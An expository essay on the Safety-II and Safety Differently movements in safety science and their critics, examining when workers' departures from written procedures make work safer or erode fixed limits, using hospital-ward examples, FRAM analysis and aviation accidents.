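# Safety-II, Safety Differently and their critics on procedural compliance

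## Safety-II, Safety Differently and two ways of seeing a safety rule

Safety-II and Safety Differently are two linked movements in safety science, the field that studies why accidents happen in hazardous work and how organisations can prevent them. Both took their present names in the 2010s. Their supporters start from the familiar observation that workers seldom do a job exactly as the written procedure describes, and that most of the time nobody is harmed. They conclude that safety comes largely from workers' skill at adjusting what they do, and that managers who insist on strict compliance get paperwork and workarounds, which are departures from a prescribed procedure to get the work done despite an obstacle. Critics reply that the idea is vague, that nobody has properly tested it, and that it loosens limits that must stay fixed.

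### From accident models to resilience engineering

According to *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015), industrial safety specialists shifted their attention in the second half of the twentieth century from faulty technology to fallible humans, and then to organisations and their culture. The models they used to explain accidents changed much less. The oldest, which H. W. Heinrich drew in 1931, is a row of dominoes in which one event topples the next until somebody is injured. The best known is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, which represents an organisation's defences as slices of cheese with holes in them. An accident happens when the holes in every slice line up.

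A rival line of thought began in the 1980s and 1990s. Le Coze (2022), in *The 'new view' of human error*, traces it to the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, Erik Hollnagel and the American researcher David Woods. Their school, called cognitive systems engineering, disagreed with Reason about what "human error" is. In the early 2000s Sidney Dekker turned the school's ideas into what he called the "new view". The old view explains an accident by the operator's error, whereas the new view treats "error" as a judgement people make afterwards about actions that made sense to the operator at the time. An investigator who finds an error therefore still has most of the explaining to do. Le Coze adds that Dekker soon attacked Reason's legacy more radically than his predecessors had.

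Resilience engineering grew out of the same circle. It studies how an organisation adjusts before, during and after a disturbance and keeps working throughout. Hollnagel and Woods edited its founding volume in 2006 with Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who in 2020 wrote one of the harshest attacks on Hollnagel's later work. Dekker also helped develop the field. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, reports a standing objection that the field offered little new, because researchers on "high reliability organisations", which run dangerous operations with few accidents, had already spent years studying why things go right.

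Hollnagel's next project was Safety-II, which he and three co-authors presented in a 2013 white paper for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. A book followed in 2014, and in 2015 he adapted the white paper for health care with Robert Wears, an emergency physician, and Jeffrey Braithwaite, who studies health systems. Dekker's book *Safety Differently* came out at about the same time. A third strand, Human and Organizational Performance (HOP), came from the American nuclear industry, and its best-known author is Todd Conklin.

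Supporters and critics alike group the three together as the "New View", but the label is used inconsistently. Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, notes that Hollnagel does not count Safety-II as New View, and that in 2020 Hollnagel also excluded Safety Differently because one of its aims is to reduce injuries. Le Coze finds three versions of the "new view" in Dekker's writing alone. Anyone who argues for or against "the New View" therefore needs to specify whose version they mean.

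### What the names mean

Hollnagel coined the term Safety-I for the ordinary understanding of safety, which he wanted to criticize. Hardly anyone outside the Safety-II community uses the term, as Haavik points out, so only that community has willingly taken part in the debate between Safety-I and Safety-II.

Hollnagel and colleagues define Safety-I as a state in which as few things as possible go wrong. Safety-II is a state in which as many things as possible go right, or more fully, a system's ability to function as required under varying conditions. At first hearing this sounds like one definition put twice, since fewer failures means more successes. The difference lies in where each definition would have people look. If a task fails once in 10,000 attempts, a safety department of the Safety-I kind studies the one failure. Hollnagel and colleagues want it to study the other 9,999 as well,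 because they think people succeed and fail by the same means, namely by adjusting their work to the conditions. They set the two approaches side by side on five points:

| | Safety-I | Safety-II |
|---|---|---|
| What safety is | As few things as possible go wrong | As many things as possible go right |
| How managers act | They react to an accident, or to a risk they judge unacceptable | They try continuously to anticipate developments |
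| How managers see workers | Mainly as a liability or hazard | As a resource that gives the system flexibility |
| Why they investigate accidents | To find the failures that caused them | To understand how the work usually goes right, and from there how it went wrong |
| Why they assess risks | To judge how likely the causes are | To find conditions in which variation in the work becomes hard to monitor or control |

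Hollnagel and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches in the table. They write that most adverse events are simple enough for the familiar methods, or can be treated as simple without serious consequences, and that Safety-II is for the growing number that don't fit either description. They also grant that well-engineered systems, such as those in aviation, mining and manufacturing, need few adjustments. An airline can cancel a flight in bad weather, but an emergency department often has to treat patients however bad the conditions are, so its staff have to improvise more.

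However, some sentences in the white paper seem to conflict with this conclusion. One is the claim that "safety cannot be managed by imposing constraints on normal work". If that were true without qualification, it would be hard to see which of the old constraints a manager should keep. Hollnagel and colleagues probably mean that constraints alone are not enough, but critics have some excuse for answering the sweeping claim as written.

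In Safety Differently, Dekker defines safety as the presence of positives, not the absence of negatives. In practice this means treating workers as the source of solutions, moving decisions towards them and cutting back safety bureaucracy. HOP has the most conventional definition, that safety is the presence of defences. When something goes wrong, its followers look for traps in the work situation that invite mistakes, then remove the traps or build defences against them, which is close to what Reason recommended. In Cooper's comparison, HOP and Safety Differently still aim to reduce injuries, while Safety-II does not.

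None of the three has a fixed set of steps, as their advocates admit. Cooper cites one advocate who calls HOP a movement rather than a programme, another who calls Safety Differently a mental model, and Hollnagel, who describes Safety-II as a new perspective rather than a new practice. Cooper criticises this lack of steps but overstates it a bit, since he also describes a Safety-II method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method. An analyst using it maps a system's functions and works out how ordinary variation in several of them could combine to cause an accident.

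### Work-as-imagined and work-as-done

Much of the argument depends on two terms. Work-as-imagined is the task as designers, managers and regulators believe it happens, or think it should happen. Work-as-done is the task as workers carry it out. Hollnagel and colleagues trace the faith in work-as-imagined to Frederick Taylor's early twentieth-century "scientific management", in which an expert breaks a task into parts, finds the best method and gives it to workers to follow. Taylor was not trying to improve safety, but on their account his successors took from him the belief that if the plan is good, safety is a matter of making the work match it.

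A made-up but ordinary case shows how the two can differ. A nurse is giving out the evening medicines on a ward that is one nurse short. The procedure requires her to take the patients in bed order, check each wristband against the chart, have a second nurse check every insulin dose at the bedside, and sign for each medicine as the patient takes it. Its writer assumed a full shift. Tonight the only other nurse is busy with a patient who has fallen. So she goes first to the diabetic patient whose supper has already arrived, and leaves the vitamin tablets until last. Her colleague checks the insulin from the door of the bay instead of at the bedside. The first nurse signs three charts together at the end, but she still checks every wristband.

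The patients get the right medicines. The next morning, the charts show a round done by the book, and the ward manager has no way of learning that it wasn't. Hollnagel and colleagues say this gap between what managers believe and what staff do arises partly because people far from the front line learn about the work late and at second or third hand.

They say that some of these adjustments maintain the conditions the work needs, some make up for missing time, materials or information, and some avoid conditions known to cause harm. Following every instruction to the letter is often not feasible. They mention a clinical guideline of fifty pages or more for a complaint as common as headache, and health departments with over 2,000 policies technically in force. A clinician who read and applied all of it for each patient would have almost no time left for care.

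An adjustment does not have to break a rule. In *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism*, Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues, including Dekker (2022), interviewed members of a Dutch air force squadron, who described how they request training terrain. The prescribed paperwork takes at least two weeks, so the squadron sends everything the authorities need on a single sheet of A4. The rules permit this, though nobody designed them with it in mind. The nurse's reordering of her round is perhaps a small breach, and the insulin check from the doorway a larger one. The term "work-as-done" covers all three, which is convenient but equally a weakness, because it does not distinguish permitted adjustments from breaches.

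### Two models of a rule

Researchers were studying why people break safety rules long before anyone spoke of Safety-II. In their 2013 paper *Working to rule, or working safely?*, Hale and Borys reviewed the research on workplace rules published since 1986, drawing on psychology, sociology, ethnography, organisational studies and behavioural economics. They found two models of what a rule is.

In the top-down model, rules are fixed and comprehensive limits on workers' freedom of choice. Experts write them, management imposes them on the people who do the hazardous work, and a violation is bad behaviour that management should suppress. In the bottom-up model, rules are local and changing. The people who do the work are the experts. They build the rules from experience, and competence is largely the ability to adapt a rule to the variety of real situations.

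Hale and Borys listed strengths and weaknesses of each model, and Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues reproduce the list with explanations. The strengths of the top-down model are that regulators can check conduct against a written text, everyone knows the consequences of a violation, and novices who cannot yet judge a situation have something to follow. Its weaknesses are that it treats workers as robots and rule-making as something management does once. Management can respond to exceptions only by adding rules, so the rulebook grows, and when a rule conflicts with reality, reality has to change to match the rule.

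The bottom-up model handles exceptions well because it allows for them. But rules change locally, where regulators can't see the changes and newcomers struggle to learn them, and the organisation may neglect to manage its rules at all. The most important weakness here is that nobody can tell from outside whether a worker departed from a rule because she knew enough to vary it or because she mistrusts rules in general.

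On the top-down model, the nurse's evening contains several violations, and the remedy is a reminder or perhaps a new procedure for short-staffed shifts. On the bottom-up model, her evening shows competence. Both readings seem to miss that moving the diabetic patient to the front was good nursing, while checking from the doorway made the check worse, because the second nurse could no longer see whose wrist the band was on. The bottom-up model by itself does not distinguish between these two changes.

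Part of the trouble is the word "rule". Hale, Borys and Adams, in *Safety regulation*, use it for any routine that anybody devises, including one worker's own habits, so that the doorway check would itself become a rule if the ward kept it up. They then sort rules by how much they leave open:

- A goal states an outcome and leaves the means to the person, as in "drive safely".
- A process rule states how to arrive at the right behaviour, for example by assessing the risks before any new task.
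- An action rule states the behaviour itself, such as wearing an approved hard hat anywhere on a building site.

Action rules are the easiest to check, but they also meet the most exceptions, and Hale and colleagues warn that following one can be dangerous in some circumstances. They say very few "golden rules" have no exceptions. They also describe situations in which organisations have good reason to use action rules. In an emergency there is little time to decide, and where many people must coordinate, a rule is useful because everybody keeps it. A driver who adapts the rule about which side of the road to use, however expertly, defeats its purpose.

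So a single manual may contain very different kinds of instructions. Provan and Rae (2019), in a chapter for Australian safety professionals, list "setting hard boundaries" as one purpose of rules and procedures and "resources for action" as another. A hard boundary is meant to hold whatever the circumstances, while a resource for action is closer to a recipe, which a good cook may change. Much of the disagreement about procedural compliance arises because people have different kinds of rules in mind.

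### The critics and the open question

Three critics come up repeatedly. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, writes that in forty years of safety engineering she has met no industry that works as Hollnagel's Safety-I describes. She calls Safety-II "a giant step backward" and proposes her own approach, Safety-III, in which engineers control hazards across the whole system. Cooper, a safety consultant in the United States, argues that the New View is a collection of untested propositions and that no peer-reviewed study shows it reducing injuries. In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023), the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins argues that Dekker developed Safety Differently partly by misrepresenting Reason's Swiss cheese model. He accuses Leveson, a fellow critic, of misrepresenting it too.

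The critics disagree with the New View less than their tone suggests. Cooper lists the idea that people are the solution among the points on which the old and new views agree. The harder disagreement is about what happens on the nurse's ward over the following months. The doorway check did no harm the first time, so the two nurses do it again on the next busy evening, and eventually on quiet evenings too. Later the check shrinks to a nod. Nobody decides to abolish the second check, and each step looks normal to the people taking it. Safety researchers call this drift. The freedom to adjust that let the nurse get insulin to a patient on time also let the ward lose a safeguard, and on the first evening the two adjustments looked much alike. When does departing from a written rule make work safer, and when does it weaken a limit that somebody will later need?

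## The theory that everyday variation in work creates safety

Hollnagel's theory would explain why the nurse's helpful change and her harmful one were so hard to tell apart. Leveson thinks most of the theory is obvious or wrong.

### From incomplete instructions to a common source

Hollnagel and colleagues call a system tractable if people can follow how it functions and describe it fairly simply. They call it intractable if nobody fully knows how it works, describing it takes many details, and it changes before anyone can finish the description. A pharmaceutical production line is tractable and an emergency department is not. Nobody can write complete instructions for an intractable system, so the people who work in it have to fill in what the instructions leave out.

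The shortage that forces people to adjust their work also limits how well they can adjust it. A nurse with enough time to work out the best order for her round would have had time to do the round as written. Hollnagel and colleagues therefore call the adjustments approximate, meaning good enough under most conditions but never perfect. The adjustments reflect what Hollnagel calls the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, the constant choice between spending time preparing a job and spending time doing it.

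From here Hollnagel reaches his most distinctive claim, the equivalence of success and failure. If work usually goes well because people make approximate adjustments, then those same adjustments also explain why it goes badly when an approximation misses. A light bulb either works or has burned out, but Hollnagel and colleagues deny that human work can be sorted this way, because a person performs sometimes better and sometimes worse but never stops altogether. In their view, whatever went wrong today has almost certainly gone right many times before.

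They infer that managers cannot prevent failures by suppressing variation, since doing so would suppress the successes too. This inference is hasty, because two outcomes with a common source can still be separated if somebody knows where the danger lies. A driver's steering keeps the car on a mountain road and, very occasionally, takes it off. A crash barrier at the cliff edge prevents many of these accidents and barely interferes with safe driving.

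The theory also changes what an accident investigator can expect to find. According to Hollnagel and colleagues, some accidents are "emergent", meaning that they arise from a combination of temporary conditions and leave no lasting fault. For example, a nurse had a headache, a doctor's daughter was getting married, and two departments were quarrelling over money that day. Investigators have to infer such causes afterwards, and hospitals can't eliminate them. But a hospital can study how staff normally cope when a nurse is distracted, and improve that.

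Hollnagel and colleagues therefore advise managers to study how ordinary work succeeds, to choose what to study by how often it happens rather than by how severe the result was, and to give staff time to reflect on their work. They also argue that if safety means the absence of accidents, a manager who achieves perfect safety has nothing to count and cannot show that last year's budget did any good. Counting acceptable outcomes would always give the manager results to report.

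### Functional resonance on a hospital ward

Hollnagel borrowed the term "resonance" to describe accidents in which several ordinary variations in work, each harmless alone, combine and reinforce one another. Small pushes timed to a playground swing's motion add up in the same way, taking it higher than any single push could.

Analysts use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to look for ways that ordinary variations in work could combine. The analyst lists the task's functions, meaning the things that people or machines have to do, and notes how the result of each ordinarily varies, for instance by coming late or being imprecise. She then traces which functions depend on which. One function may need another's result as its starting point, precondition, resource or control, and may need it by a certain time. Finally, she looks for places where variations could meet, and for ways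 to monitor them, dampen the harmful combinations and strengthen the helpful ones.

Another made-up example from the ward is giving a diabetic patient insulin before supper. Insulin lowers blood sugar, so a patient who has the injection and then does not eat can lose consciousness.

| Function | What the rest of the task needs from it | Ordinary variation | Why it usually does no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
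| Measure blood sugar | A reading from which the nurse works out the dose | On a busy evening the reading is forty minutes old | Blood sugar seldom changes much in that time |
| Bring supper | Food within reach when the insulin starts to act | The trolley comes half an hour late | Somebody notices the empty table and waits |
| Check the dose | A second pair of eyes before the injection | The colleague checks from the doorway | The dose is nearly always right |
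| Inject | Insulin shortly before the meal | The nurse injects at the usual time, out of habit | Supper is nearly always there |

Some months after that first evening, all four variations happen at once. The patient's blood sugar has been falling since a session with the physiotherapist, so the old reading is too high and the dose is slightly too large. The trolley is late. The nurse injects at the usual time because eight other patients are waiting. Her colleague would have seen the empty table from the bedside, but is standing in the doorway again. The patient loses consciousness before the food arrives. He would probably have been fine if any one of the four functions had gone as the procedure intends.

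Although FRAM is not a numerical method, simple arithmetic shows why such combinations matter. If an old reading, a late trolley and a doorway check each happen independently on one evening in ten, all three coincide on one evening in a thousand. If short staffing causes all three, so that they always fall on the same evenings, they coincide on one evening in ten. A manager who audited each function separately would see the same figures in both cases.

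The analyst now has several remedies. The kitchen could ring the ward when the trolley is late, the nurse could take a fresh reading whenever the last is more than a quarter of an hour old, or the ward could adopt a rule that nobody injects until the tray is on the table. The last is probably the best of the three, but it constrains normal work, and the white paper says safety cannot be managed that way. Elsewhere in the same paper, Hollnagel and colleagues make the milder claim that variability should be managed "rather than just constraining it", and FRAM only makes sense under that claim.

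The method also has a practical problem. Leveson argues in her 2020 paper that most jobs can be done in too many ways for anyone to predict all the variations and establish which are dangerous. Four functions that can each go one of two ways give 16 combinations, and thirty such functions give more than a billion. Safety engineers therefore work backwards, starting from a dangerous state and looking for ways it could arise. The ward analysis also depended on knowing the danger beforehand, since an analyst who didn't know that insulin without food is dangerous would have had no reason to care whether the trolley was late. FRAM can help her see how ordinary work might lead to a danger, but she has to know about the danger already.

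### Whether anybody practises Safety-I

Before Leveson criticizes the theory's account of variation, she accuses Hollnagel of arguing against a straw man. His 2014 book attributes to engineers the beliefs that designers can foresee everything and that a machine's user is close to an automaton. She looked for citations and examples and found almost none. She replies that engineers talk constantly about "unknown unknowns" and leave people in charge of automated systems because people can deal with what the designers did not foresee.

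As counter-evidence, Leveson cites System Safety, which American defence engineers developed in the 1950s to find dangers in a design before anyone built it. NASA adopted it after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts at Cape Kennedy in 1967. In a later paper on health care, she points out that hospitals also act preventively, sterilising instruments before any outbreak occurs.

The white paper, which Hollnagel and his colleagues wrote before either of Leveson's papers, partly meets this criticism. Its account of Safety-I includes assessing risks and acting on unacceptable ones, so it does not describe Safety-I as purely reactive. It is also about health care, where Leveson concedes a good deal. She writes that hospitals have put much of their effort into investigating after the fact, with unsophisticated techniques, and that workplace safety comes closest to Hollnagel's description. She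 also accepts one row of his table as common practice, agreeing that most investigators look for a chain of failures and a root cause at the start of it.

Safety-I is a badly wrong description of aviation or nuclear submarines, and an exaggerated but partly true description of how a hospital handles an incident report. The inaccuracy matters because Hollnagel argues for Safety-II partly by elimination. Showing that it is foolish to wait for accidents gives no reason to prefer Safety-II over an engineering discipline that doesn't wait for them either.

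Three years later, Hopkins accused Leveson herself of attacking a straw man. In her book *Engineering a Safer World* she had called Reason's Swiss cheese model a reinvention of Heinrich's dominoes. Hopkins answers that the two work in opposite ways. The first domino to fall is a sufficient cause, because it brings down all the rest. In Reason's model, one barrier's failure does not cause the next to fail, and an accident happens only if every barrier fails. Each failure is therefore a necessary cause, or what lawyers call a "but-for" cause, without which the accident would not have happened. Hopkins adds that Leveson is also wrong to say that Reason ignored the organisation and stopped at human error, because Reason traced failed barriers back to management decisions that could lie dormant for years. Hopkins finds Leveson's own approach very similar to Reason's.

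Dekker's attack on Reason is more philosophical. He treats the Swiss cheese model as a product of seventeenth-century physics, and reads Newton's third law, that every action has an equal and opposite reaction, as implying that big accidents must have big causes. Hopkins points out that the law does not imply this. The trigger of a gun pushes back on the finger as hard as the finger pushes on it, however much damage the bullet does. Dekker also doubts the value of looking back for the causes of a complex organisation's accidents, since nobody can predict its future. Hopkins argues that this confuses the two kinds of cause. An investigator can help prevent the next accident without predicting it, by finding something that would have stopped the last one.

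Hopkins does not discuss Hollnagel's theory of variation, but his distinction bears on it. Each of the four variations on the ward was a but-for cause of the patient's collapse, although Hollnagel and colleagues say that nobody can explain emergent accidents by the principles of causality. Leveson makes a similar point about traffic jams. Nobody can predict a jam by examining single cars, but the number of lanes, the hour and the drivers' habits can explain it. Emergent accidents therefore have causes, and functional resonance makes a narrower but still useful contribution by drawing attention to conditions that were never barriers, such as the supper trolley, and to the shared pressure that makes them coincide. Hopkins allows in a footnote that real barriers often depend on one another too.

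He also admits that every accident has endlessly many but-for causes, since an injured worker would not have been hurt if they had stayed at home. He advises investigators to pick the causes that somebody can control. That is sensible, but investigators are still choosing, so Hollnagel is partly right that they construct causes.

### What counts as going right

Leveson criticizes the phrase "go right" more strongly than anything else in the theory, because more things can go right without safety improving. She imagines a chemical plant that meets its daily production quota while releasing toxic chemicals into the surroundings. Its production and pollution can increase together. A hospital can likewise serve better meals without making anybody safer, or raise its profits by cutting staff and make patients less safe.

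She then takes Hollnagel's claim, in his 2014 book, that it is more important for things to go right than for them not to go wrong, and gives its vague words definite meanings. If going right means that there is no accident, the claim is empty because it ranks the absence of accidents above itself. If it means something wider, such as passengers enjoying their flight, the claim dangerously ranks their enjoyment above the plane not crashing.

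Hollnagel's reasoning holds in the special case where a fixed number of attempts each end in success or failure and everyone judges them by one standard, because each extra success then means one fewer failure. A thousand insulin injections come close to meeting these conditions. The chemical plant does not, because on the same day it can succeed by one standard and fail by another.

Hollnagel and colleagues partly answer this in the white paper by asking managers to maximise the number of "intended and acceptable outcomes". This is narrower than whatever somebody is pleased with, since a plant that poisons its neighbours is not producing acceptable outcomes. But somebody has to specify what is unacceptable, and to whom, before anyone can count these outcomes, and Leveson wants Hollnagel to specify it.

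Safety-III begins with Leveson's definition of safety as freedom from losses that the system's stakeholders consider unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to such a loss. For a chemical plant, the goal might be to produce a set number of pounds of ethylene a day, and the safety constraints would be no explosions, no pollution outside the plant's fence and no deaths or serious injuries among its workers. Engineers then try to remove the hazards from the design. If they cannot, they try to make the hazards rarer, and failing that, to keep them from causing a loss or to limit the damage.

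Hospital tubing illustrates why changing a design is preferred to relying on a rule. Staff sometimes connect a line for medicine, oxygen or liquid food to the wrong port. Connectors of different shapes make this mistake impossible, while a policy telling staff to be careful only makes it rarer. Universal connectors are cheaper, though. Leveson applies the same thinking to managers, regulators and software. She treats the whole organisation as a set of controls with feedback between them, and an accident as a sign that the controls were inadequate.

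Leveson says science cannot determine how much safety is enough, because the answer depends on people's values. Her definition has the advantage of making people argue about that openly before the work begins. Her claims about Safety-III's record deserve some caution. She credits systems engineering with airlines' very low accident rates. She also calls the approach "promising and proven" for health care, but several of the applications she cites are master's theses and workshop presentations.

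The objection to "go right" still holds, and it is strongest against a claim that Hollnagel and colleagues present as an advantage of Safety-II. They say that spending on safety is also spending on productivity, and add in passing that Safety-II resolves the possible conflict between the two. A measure that combines output and safety cannot show when a firm sacrifices one for the other. Leveson also believes that preventing accidents usually helps productivity. But she describes outpatient surgery units where doctors and nurses often waive staffing ratios and pre-operation checks because these slow the flow of patients. A count of successful operations would make such a unit look better and better until something went badly wrong.

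A related objection is that safety and reliability are different. A gun that fires every time is reliable, but whether it is safe depends on whether its owner is alone in a desert or in a crowded shopping centre. An Airbus A320 landing at Warsaw in heavy rain ran off the end of the runway even though every part did what its specification required. The software had registered the plane as still airborne, so it blocked the reverse thrust that the crew needed to slow down, as its designers had intended it to do in the air.

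Leveson directs this criticism mainly at the high-reliability researchers, but she also says that Hollnagel appears to believe only failures cause accidents. She is wrong about Hollnagel, who writes with his colleagues that some accidents are best understood as the result of coupled variations, without any distinct failure. The Warsaw accident fits that description reasonably well.

One of the best illustrations of Hollnagel's equivalence comes from Leveson herself. A nurse did not give a patient a particular medicine before an operation. She had never given it in similar cases and no harm had followed, but this operation was new to the hospital and required it, and nobody had told her. The doctor thought somebody else was responsible, the handover included no question about the medicine, and the electronic record did not show whose job it was. The omission happened three times before investigators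 applied Leveson's methods. The nurse had done the same thing when the outcome was bad as in the earlier cases that went well. Leveson's remedies all change the system around her, including the handover, the record and the way the hospital introduces new procedures.

### Rasmussen's boundary and learning from success

Both sides can draw support from a model that Rasmussen published in 1997. He pictured an organisation's work as a point moving in a space with three edges. Beyond the first the organisation goes bankrupt, beyond the second the work is more than people will tolerate, and beyond the third it is unsafe. Managers push the point away from bankruptcy, and workers, who reasonably look for easier ways to do things, push it away from overload. Both pushes tend to move it towards the safety edge. Ordinary variation in people's work also makes the point wander, and eventually it crosses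 that edge.

Hollnagel's side uses the model to explain why decent people doing normal work have accidents. Leveson uses it to argue that normal work is a poor way to learn about safety. People can see financial trouble in the accounts and overload in tired staff, but they usually discover the limit of safe work only by crossing it. Even then they often do not notice, because nothing goes wrong, as on the evenings when the doorway check did no harm.

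Leveson gives the example of her husband, who always fills the petrol tank before he brings the car home. She never looks at the gauge, until the day he forgets and she is stranded. From all the times that things went right, she had learned that she did not need to check. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had treated patients hundreds of times before a design flaw and a change in its operators' habits combined to give a patient a massive overdose. In such cases people lower their estimate of the risk although the risk itself has not fallen, and Leveson thinks that this overconfidence lies behind most major accidents.

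Hollnagel and colleagues anticipated part of this. They tell managers to remain sensitive to the possibility of failure and to resist confirmation bias, the habit of noticing only what supports an existing belief. They also warn that many accidents come from an accumulation of shortcuts with too little supervision. Such warnings are hard to follow. A better reply within the theory is that studying how work succeeds is different from taking comfort in its success. Someone who watched Leveson's household for a month would have seen that only her husband checked the petrol, and could have said so before the tank ran dry. An observer on the ward could have recorded the doorway check on any uneventful evening.

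Leveson wants much the same information. She asks for oversight of operations to see whether the designers' assumptions still hold, and she praises the confidential reports in which pilots describe their own mistakes and confusion, because these expose design flaws before a plane crashes. Her objection is still a good reason not to treat a clean record as evidence of safety. It isn't a reason to avoid watching ordinary work, provided the observer knows which details matter. For example, an observer has to ask what the bedside check is for to see why the doorway check matters.

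Rasmussen's model also poses some difficulty for Leveson, because if people usually find the limit of safe work only by crossing it, engineers cannot have located all of it beforehand, however good their hazard analysis. Leveson accepts this, since she calls accidents a source of information about false assumptions. But it strengthens the case for watching work closely where the limit might be.

Leveson's criticism is stronger on which events to study. Hollnagel and colleagues prefer frequent, minor events because they are easier to understand and manage, and because their costs add up. Leveson replies that in complex systems rare disasters often have different causes from common mishaps, so a hospital could become excellent at preventing falls and learn nothing about how a radiation machine might overdose patients. The white paper gives good reasons for studying small events, but they do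 not show that doing so will prevent disasters.

### Variation that crosses the line

Hollnagel states the equivalence claim in his books as "things basically happen in the same way, regardless of the outcome", which Leveson finds nearly unintelligible. A car stops in time because the driver braked, and hits the car ahead because he didn't. These are different events with different causes. Everybody already knows why drivers usually stop, so an investigator needs to find out why this one didn't.

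However, her own list of reasons why drivers usually don't crash includes one that supports Hollnagel. Sometimes, she writes, the driver was not paying attention but there was nobody in front of him. That driver behaved just like the one who crashed, so the same conduct can end in success or failure, depending on the rest of the situation. An investigator needs to know both what the two cases share and how they differ. Someone who looks only for the difference may conclude that the driver who crashed was careless and do nothing about thousands of equally inattentive drivers, while someone who looks only at what is normal will not discover why it was fatal this time.

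Leveson's position on variation is more moderate than her tone. In the health care paper, she writes that people usually vary their work for very good reasons, and that engineers rely on operators not to follow a procedure blindly when it is unsafe. In her view, variation becomes a safety problem when it goes outside safe boundaries, and designers should make sure that nobody is harmed even then. Hollnagel and colleagues take a similar position when they ask risk assessors to look for conditions in which variation becomes hard to control. On either account, variation alone does not create safety. It gets the work done in conditions nobody planned for, and it is safe as long as something, such as a worker's skill or the shape of a connector, keeps it within safe boundaries.

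Leveson also argues that people can improvise only with what the designers gave them. They need to learn that something is wrong in time to respond, and they need some means of acting on it. Praising the adaptability of front-line staff does not make up for missing equipment, such as a hospital's backup generator. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, highly trained operators tried to respond, but the tsunami had flooded electrical equipment in the basement, and without power they lost their instruments and many of their controls.

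In some cases, Leveson wants little or no adapting. A pilot with twenty seconds left before a crash has no time to reason from first principles, so airlines train pilots in emergency procedures and expect them to try these first. Crews must also keep the cockpit door locked in flight. In 2015 that rule helped a Germanwings co-pilot lock out his captain and fly an airliner into a mountain. Leveson still defends locked doors, because a hijacker trying to get in is much more likely than a pilot inside who must be stopped. Her judgement depends on comparing these risks across all flights. No crew could do this from its own experience, because nearly every crew could leave the door open for a whole career and see nothing go wrong.

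## The dispute over procedures, workarounds and fixed limits

The locked cockpit door is an easy rule to defend because crews seldom have a good reason to break it. Most procedures are harder to defend because following them is dangerous in some situations and departing from them is dangerous in others, and the people doing the work have to judge which situation they are in. Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, called this a double bind, nine years before he coined the name Safety Differently.

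### The double bind

His main example is an airliner that crashed into the sea near Halifax, Canada, in 1998. After the pilots smelled burning and smoke appeared in the cockpit, the co-pilot, who was flying, wanted to descend fast and suggested dumping fuel early so that the aircraft would be light enough to land. The captain told him not to descend too quickly, insisted on working through the checklists for smoke and fire, and put off the decision about fuel. The fire spread, the aircraft became uncontrollable, and all 229 people on board died.

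A pilot in that position can keep to the procedure after events have overtaken it, or depart from it without knowing enough and make things worse. If there is an accident, people will blame him for rigidity in the first case and for breaking the rules in the second. Dekker points out that nobody in the cockpit knew how badly damaged the aircraft was or how much time remained, and he does not claim that the co-pilot's plan would have worked. His account of the disagreement comes from a newspaper article of January 1999. The crash illustrates the dilemma well, but it is weak evidence that adapting would have saved anybody.

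Managers often respond to accidents by pressing staff harder to comply. Dekker argues that this makes the staff's dilemma worse, because people under pressure adopt "a more conservative response criterion". They want more evidence before they depart from a procedure, and collecting it takes time they may not have. "Response criterion" comes from signal detection theory, the mathematics of deciding whether a faint signal is present. In an invented example, a crew notices something odd on 1,000 occasions, and on 100 of them the procedure no longer fits.

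| Crew | Fails to adapt when it should | Adapts when it should not | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready to adapt | 10 of 100 | 200 of 900 | 210 |
| Under pressure to comply | 50 of 100 | 20 of 900 | 70 |
| Better at telling the cases apart | 10 of 100 | 20 of 900 | 30 |

Pressure to comply removes two-thirds of the mistakes here. It would still be a bad policy if failing to adapt did more than 4.5 times as much harm as adapting wrongly, because the 40 extra failures to adapt would then do more harm than the 180 wrong adaptations that the pressure prevents. Dekker's argument therefore shows that stricter enforcement can cause harm. Whether the benefits outweigh that harm depends on how often the procedure fits and which mistake is worse, and the answer will differ from rule to rule.

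Dekker wants organisations to aim for the bottom row. He advises them to monitor the gap between procedure and practice, find out why it exists, and train people to judge when and how to adapt. He admits that the way to teach this "remains elusive". One of the few concrete ideas he mentions is "controlled shedding". Busy pilots drop some tasks earlier than others, so an airline can decide beforehand which tasks they should drop and train them accordingly. This is sensible, but it works by adding a rule about which parts of the procedure pilots may drop.

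Dekker also questions the evidence that compliance keeps people safe. A study for an aircraft manufacturer had identified pilots' deviation from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. He replies that people deviate about as often, proportionally, before safe outcomes. If pilots skip a step on 60% of safe flights, an investigator learns nothing from finding that they skipped one before 60% of accidents. The logic is right, but it needs somebody to count deviations on safe flights, separating trivial from serious ones.

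His other evidence is more mixed. Unions can bring an organisation to a halt by "working to rule", which is good evidence that people cannot follow every rule and still finish the job. Crews on American aircraft carriers had almost no written procedures for bringing heavier aircraft into service, yet the carriers had a remarkable safety record. This shows that people can work safely without a manual, but not that they can do so without rules in the wide sense that Hale and colleagues use, which includes routines that a crew settles on at sea and teaches to newcomers.

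### How the paperwork grows

Dekker's later case against safety bureaucracy starts with how organisations respond when something goes wrong. After American fighter jets shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, headquarters in Europe sent out documents several inches thick, with rules that would "absolutely guarantee" it never happened again. Hale and colleagues explain why this reaction is so common. When an accident broke no rule, investigators tend to describe it as a gap in the rules, which somebody fills with a detailed instruction against whatever led to that accident. Regulators also have an incentive to add rules, because people are more likely to blame them for failing to prevent a new problem than for controlling an old one too heavily. By 2011 American businesses had to comply with 165,000 pages of federal regulations on all subjects.

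In *The bureaucratization of safety*, Dekker (2014) attributes the growth of safety bureaucracy only partly to government regulation. Other causes include liability, insurance and contracting work out. A firm that hires contractors wants documents that prove they work safely, and so does its insurer. Dekker accepts that bureaucracy has also brought benefits.

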